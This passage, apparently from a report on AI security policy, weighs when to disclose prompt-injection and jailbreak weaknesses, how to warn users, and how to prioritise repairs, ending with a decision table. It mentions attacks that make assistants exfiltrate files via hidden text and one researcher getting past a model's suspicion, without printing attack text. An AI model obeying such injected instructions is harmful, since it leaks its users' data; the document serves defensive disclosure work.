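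By contrast, someone stealing files with prompt injection may need to succeed only once, so even an unreliable attack on an assistant can be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Text also reaches a model much as the attacker wrote it, whereas a painted pattern has to work despite shadows, distance and camera angle.

Later tests also suggest that attacks on language models transfer better than Lohn and Hoffman's argument assumes. In Gray Swan's contests, attacks that worked once often worked again, sometimes on other companies' models. Thousands of customers may use the same hosted model, so an exploit developed on one account can work on many others. The risk still varies between customers because they connect the model to different tools and data.

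Some evidence still supports the idea that these attacks are brittle. Rehberger's attack on Claude stopped working when the model treated it as suspicious, until he found a way round this. In another test, 13 models followed injections from real web pages in only 1.6% of trials. There are also few confirmed cases of criminals using such attacks. But the trials mostly tested crude injections, and poor records could explain some of the shortage of confirmed cases. Brittleness may still be a good reason to publish a painted pattern, but researchers should test each prompt injection or jailbreak for it, for instance by repeating the attack on several days and on other products.

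Lohn and Hoffman's point about defenders has held up better. A company that connects an assistant to its own email and databases can't tell from a version number whether an attack will work on its setup, so a proof of concept would be useful. A researcher could publish a harmless one, such as hidden text that only makes the assistant add a certain word to its summary. An attacker could replace the harmless instruction with a harmful one, but the model might then refuse. For the same reason, a company whose assistant passed the harmless test would still not know how it would respond to a real attack. The vendor could instead run the real attack for customers who ask, without giving them the text.

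### Secrecy or a warning

Musser and colleagues report that experts at a July 2022 workshop reached no consensus on how to handle disclosure when a flaw has no patch. One participant thought the lack of a patch might justify more secrecy, since disclosure would make exploitation more likely. Another thought it weakened the case for secrecy, because coordinated disclosure keeps a flaw secret for a limited time mainly to encourage the vendor to produce a patch. If no patch is coming, this participant reasoned, users should hear about the flaw so that they can protect themselves.

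The participant who favoured secrecy would be right if few attackers knew of the weakness and users could do little about it, and the other would be right if many attackers knew or users had an effective mitigation. The threshold formula uses both quantities, but the participants had no measurements of either, so more discussion could hardly have settled the matter.

They could still have agreed on part of it, because users and attackers need different information. A user needs to know which feature is affected, what could happen and which setting to change, while an attacker who can't devise the attack needs the text that works. Rehberger gave users that information and left out the attack text. A researcher who does the same should still test the planned warning on a few AI agents first.

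Many of the workshop's participants agreed that people should generally know when a high-risk AI system is making decisions about them, and that companies should disclose important trade-offs they have made between security and performance. Many also stressed that this shouldn't mean telling the public about every vulnerability. Such general warnings would have some value, since Dempsey and Grotto say in *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* that too many organisations adopting AI are oblivious to its vulnerabilities. But, as with Claude, the warnings don't tell users which setting to change.

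Without a patch, there is also no obvious time to end secrecy, so the researcher and the vendor have to choose one, such as when a mitigation reaches most users or when someone finds evidence of an attack. Adding a fixed deadline would prevent the vendor from keeping the weakness secret indefinitely by doing nothing.

The British government doesn't disclose flaws it finds in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", because it sees no security benefit in fixing one flaw among many. Lohn and Hoffman worry that applying this reasoning to AI would leave users of many systems unaware of the risks. A user who knows how insecure a system is can keep confidential files away from it, even if fixing one flaw would achieve little.

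### Repairs that cost accuracy

Repairing a weakness may make a company's AI system worse at ordinary work. Musser and colleagues knew of no established process for making this trade-off. CISA's decision tree doesn't resolve it either, because the difficulty of a mitigation doesn't affect the priority. An "Act" decision means that a company should respond quickly, but it doesn't settle whether the company should accept a loss of 17 percentage points of accuracy.

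The company can start by calculating how common attacks would have to be for the repair to be worthwhile. For the image classifier from the contest, suppose that every attack fools the 79% model, and that the more resistant model gets 62% of ordinary images right and half of the attacked ones, which is slightly generous. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the resistant model is better only when more than about 25% of images are attacks. Nearly all companies can tell without a study of attackers that their own figure is lower.

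The answer changes if mistakes caused by attackers do more damage than ordinary ones. If they are 100 times as harmful, the resistant model is better once about one image in 300 is an attack. Many companies wouldn't know whether their attack rate is above or below that. Checking a random sample of images by hand, as Raff and colleagues recommend, would help them estimate it. They would have to repeat the check, since attackers who discover that the model is easy to fool may attack more often.

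Other defences don't change the model. For the T-shirt that hides its wearer, Spring and colleagues suggest requiring uniforms or using infrared cameras, since a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt. Lohn and Hoffman suggest adding independent sensors, so that an attacker has to fool more than one. When an agent's powers account for most of the risk, OWASP says that patching the technical flaw alone will not reduce the risk much, and recommends restricting the agent's tools, shortening its memory or adding human oversight.

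A company that doesn't know its attackers has a reason to prefer defences that remove access over those that only make an attack less likely to succeed. If an assistant that reads outside email can't send anything out of the company, a prompt injection can't use it to send files out, however skilled or persistent the attacker is. A persistent attacker may eventually get past a filter. But cutting off outside connections makes the assistant less useful, and an attacker may find a connection that the company overlooked.

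The company could delay choosing a permanent defence by applying restrictions only to its most sensitive data, keeping the more resistant model ready, and deciding in advance what evidence would make it switch, such as two confirmed attacks in a month. This works if the first attacks would do limited damage and someone would notice them, so it would be a poor plan for a system whose first failure could kill people.

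### Assuming the worst

Designers can avoid some of this uncertainty by assuming that the attacker is skilled, well funded and familiar with the system. A defence that holds against that attacker should also hold against weaker ones. The assumption has worked well in security, and it is a good reason for developers not to rely on hidden prompts or secret filters. On this view, designers don't need evidence about what real attackers can do.

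The assumption that a capable attacker will try every weakness is much less helpful for deciding what to repair first. Suppose a company can repair only one of two weaknesses this year. An attack on the first costs the company $1 million but takes rare expertise. An attack on the second costs $200,000, and anyone who has read a blog post about it can carry it out. If a capable attacker will certainly try both, the company should repair the first. But if real attackers would succeed against the first once in ten years and against the second five times a year, the expected annual loss is $100,000 from the first and $1 million from the second, so the company should repair the second.

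Spring and colleagues used similar reasoning to reach their score of 10.0. They had to imagine the worst plausible use and an attack that worked. They also wrote in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences. Anyone who refused to accept that risk could not use a trained model at all, so people who do use them need a way to tell which risks are larger.

Assuming the worst is more reasonable when the harm would be extreme or permanent. A city might protect its water supply before its parking app, even if attackers had tried only the app. Past attacks are also a weak guide to future ones, because criminals may turn to AI systems once easier targets become better protected. Evidence about present attackers should therefore count for less when designing a system to be used for 20 years than when choosing this month's repairs.

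### Choices that don't depend on the attacker

Some decisions are the same for almost any plausible attacker. Suppose a company can change a setting at a cost of $1,000 in staff time and inconvenience, and the change might prevent a theft that would cost $1 million. The change is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that theft by more than 0.1 percentage points. To decide, the company needs a rough estimate of the risk but not detailed data on attackers. It should still check that the setting works, because users who believe they are protected may take more risks.

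A private report to the vendor is also usually better than silence, as the worked illustration showed. The report might leak, or the vendor might ignore it, but in most cases a researcher doesn't need to estimate attackers' skill before sending it.

These cases narrow the argument for studying attackers, but they leave some hard decisions. A researcher who reports a weakness privately still has to decide whether to publish the exploit later, when the vendor has only a partial mitigation. A team has to decide whether a repair is worth a large loss of accuracy. Even simple mitigations take staff time, so a team with 300 to apply and time for 30 has to rank them. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI security decisions are easy and how many are hard, so the total value of better evidence is uncertain.

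The table lists what each decision requires and a reasonable default until better evidence is available. The defaults are judgements based on the evidence and calculations above, and good information about a particular case should override them.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Best available | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to score a general weakness, such as misclassification | What the affected systems do, and whether attackers exploit the weakness | Demonstrations on particular systems | Score each important use separately |
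| How urgently to treat a weakness in one product | Whether attackers have used it | The vendor's statement, the company's own logs, and CISA's catalogue for ordinary bugs | Work out the decision with and without exploitation; if they differ and the harm would be severe, take the more urgent one |
| Whether to tell the vendor | Whether the vendor will act and keep the details secret | The vendor's policy and its record with earlier reports | Report privately and set a date for reviewing what to publish |
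| Whether to warn users | What users can do, and how much a warning would help attackers | Tests of the draft warning on AI agents | Name the feature, the harm and the setting to change, but omit the text that works |
| Whether to publish a working exploit | How many attackers already have it, how many more could use it, and how many the mitigation stops | Signs of earlier attacks, and tests against attackers who adapt | Wait while the mitigation is only partial, unless attackers are already using the exploit and publication would help defenders |
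| Whether to accept a repair that costs accuracy | The share of inputs that are attacks, and the harm each kind of mistake does | A random sample checked by hand | Calculate the break-even share, and restrict the system's access first |
| Which repairs to make first | How often attacks would succeed without each repair, and the damage they would do | Records of exploited software bugs, and the time and money testers needed | Start with weaknesses that could cause irreversible harm, then those that attackers already use, then those that are easy to exploit |
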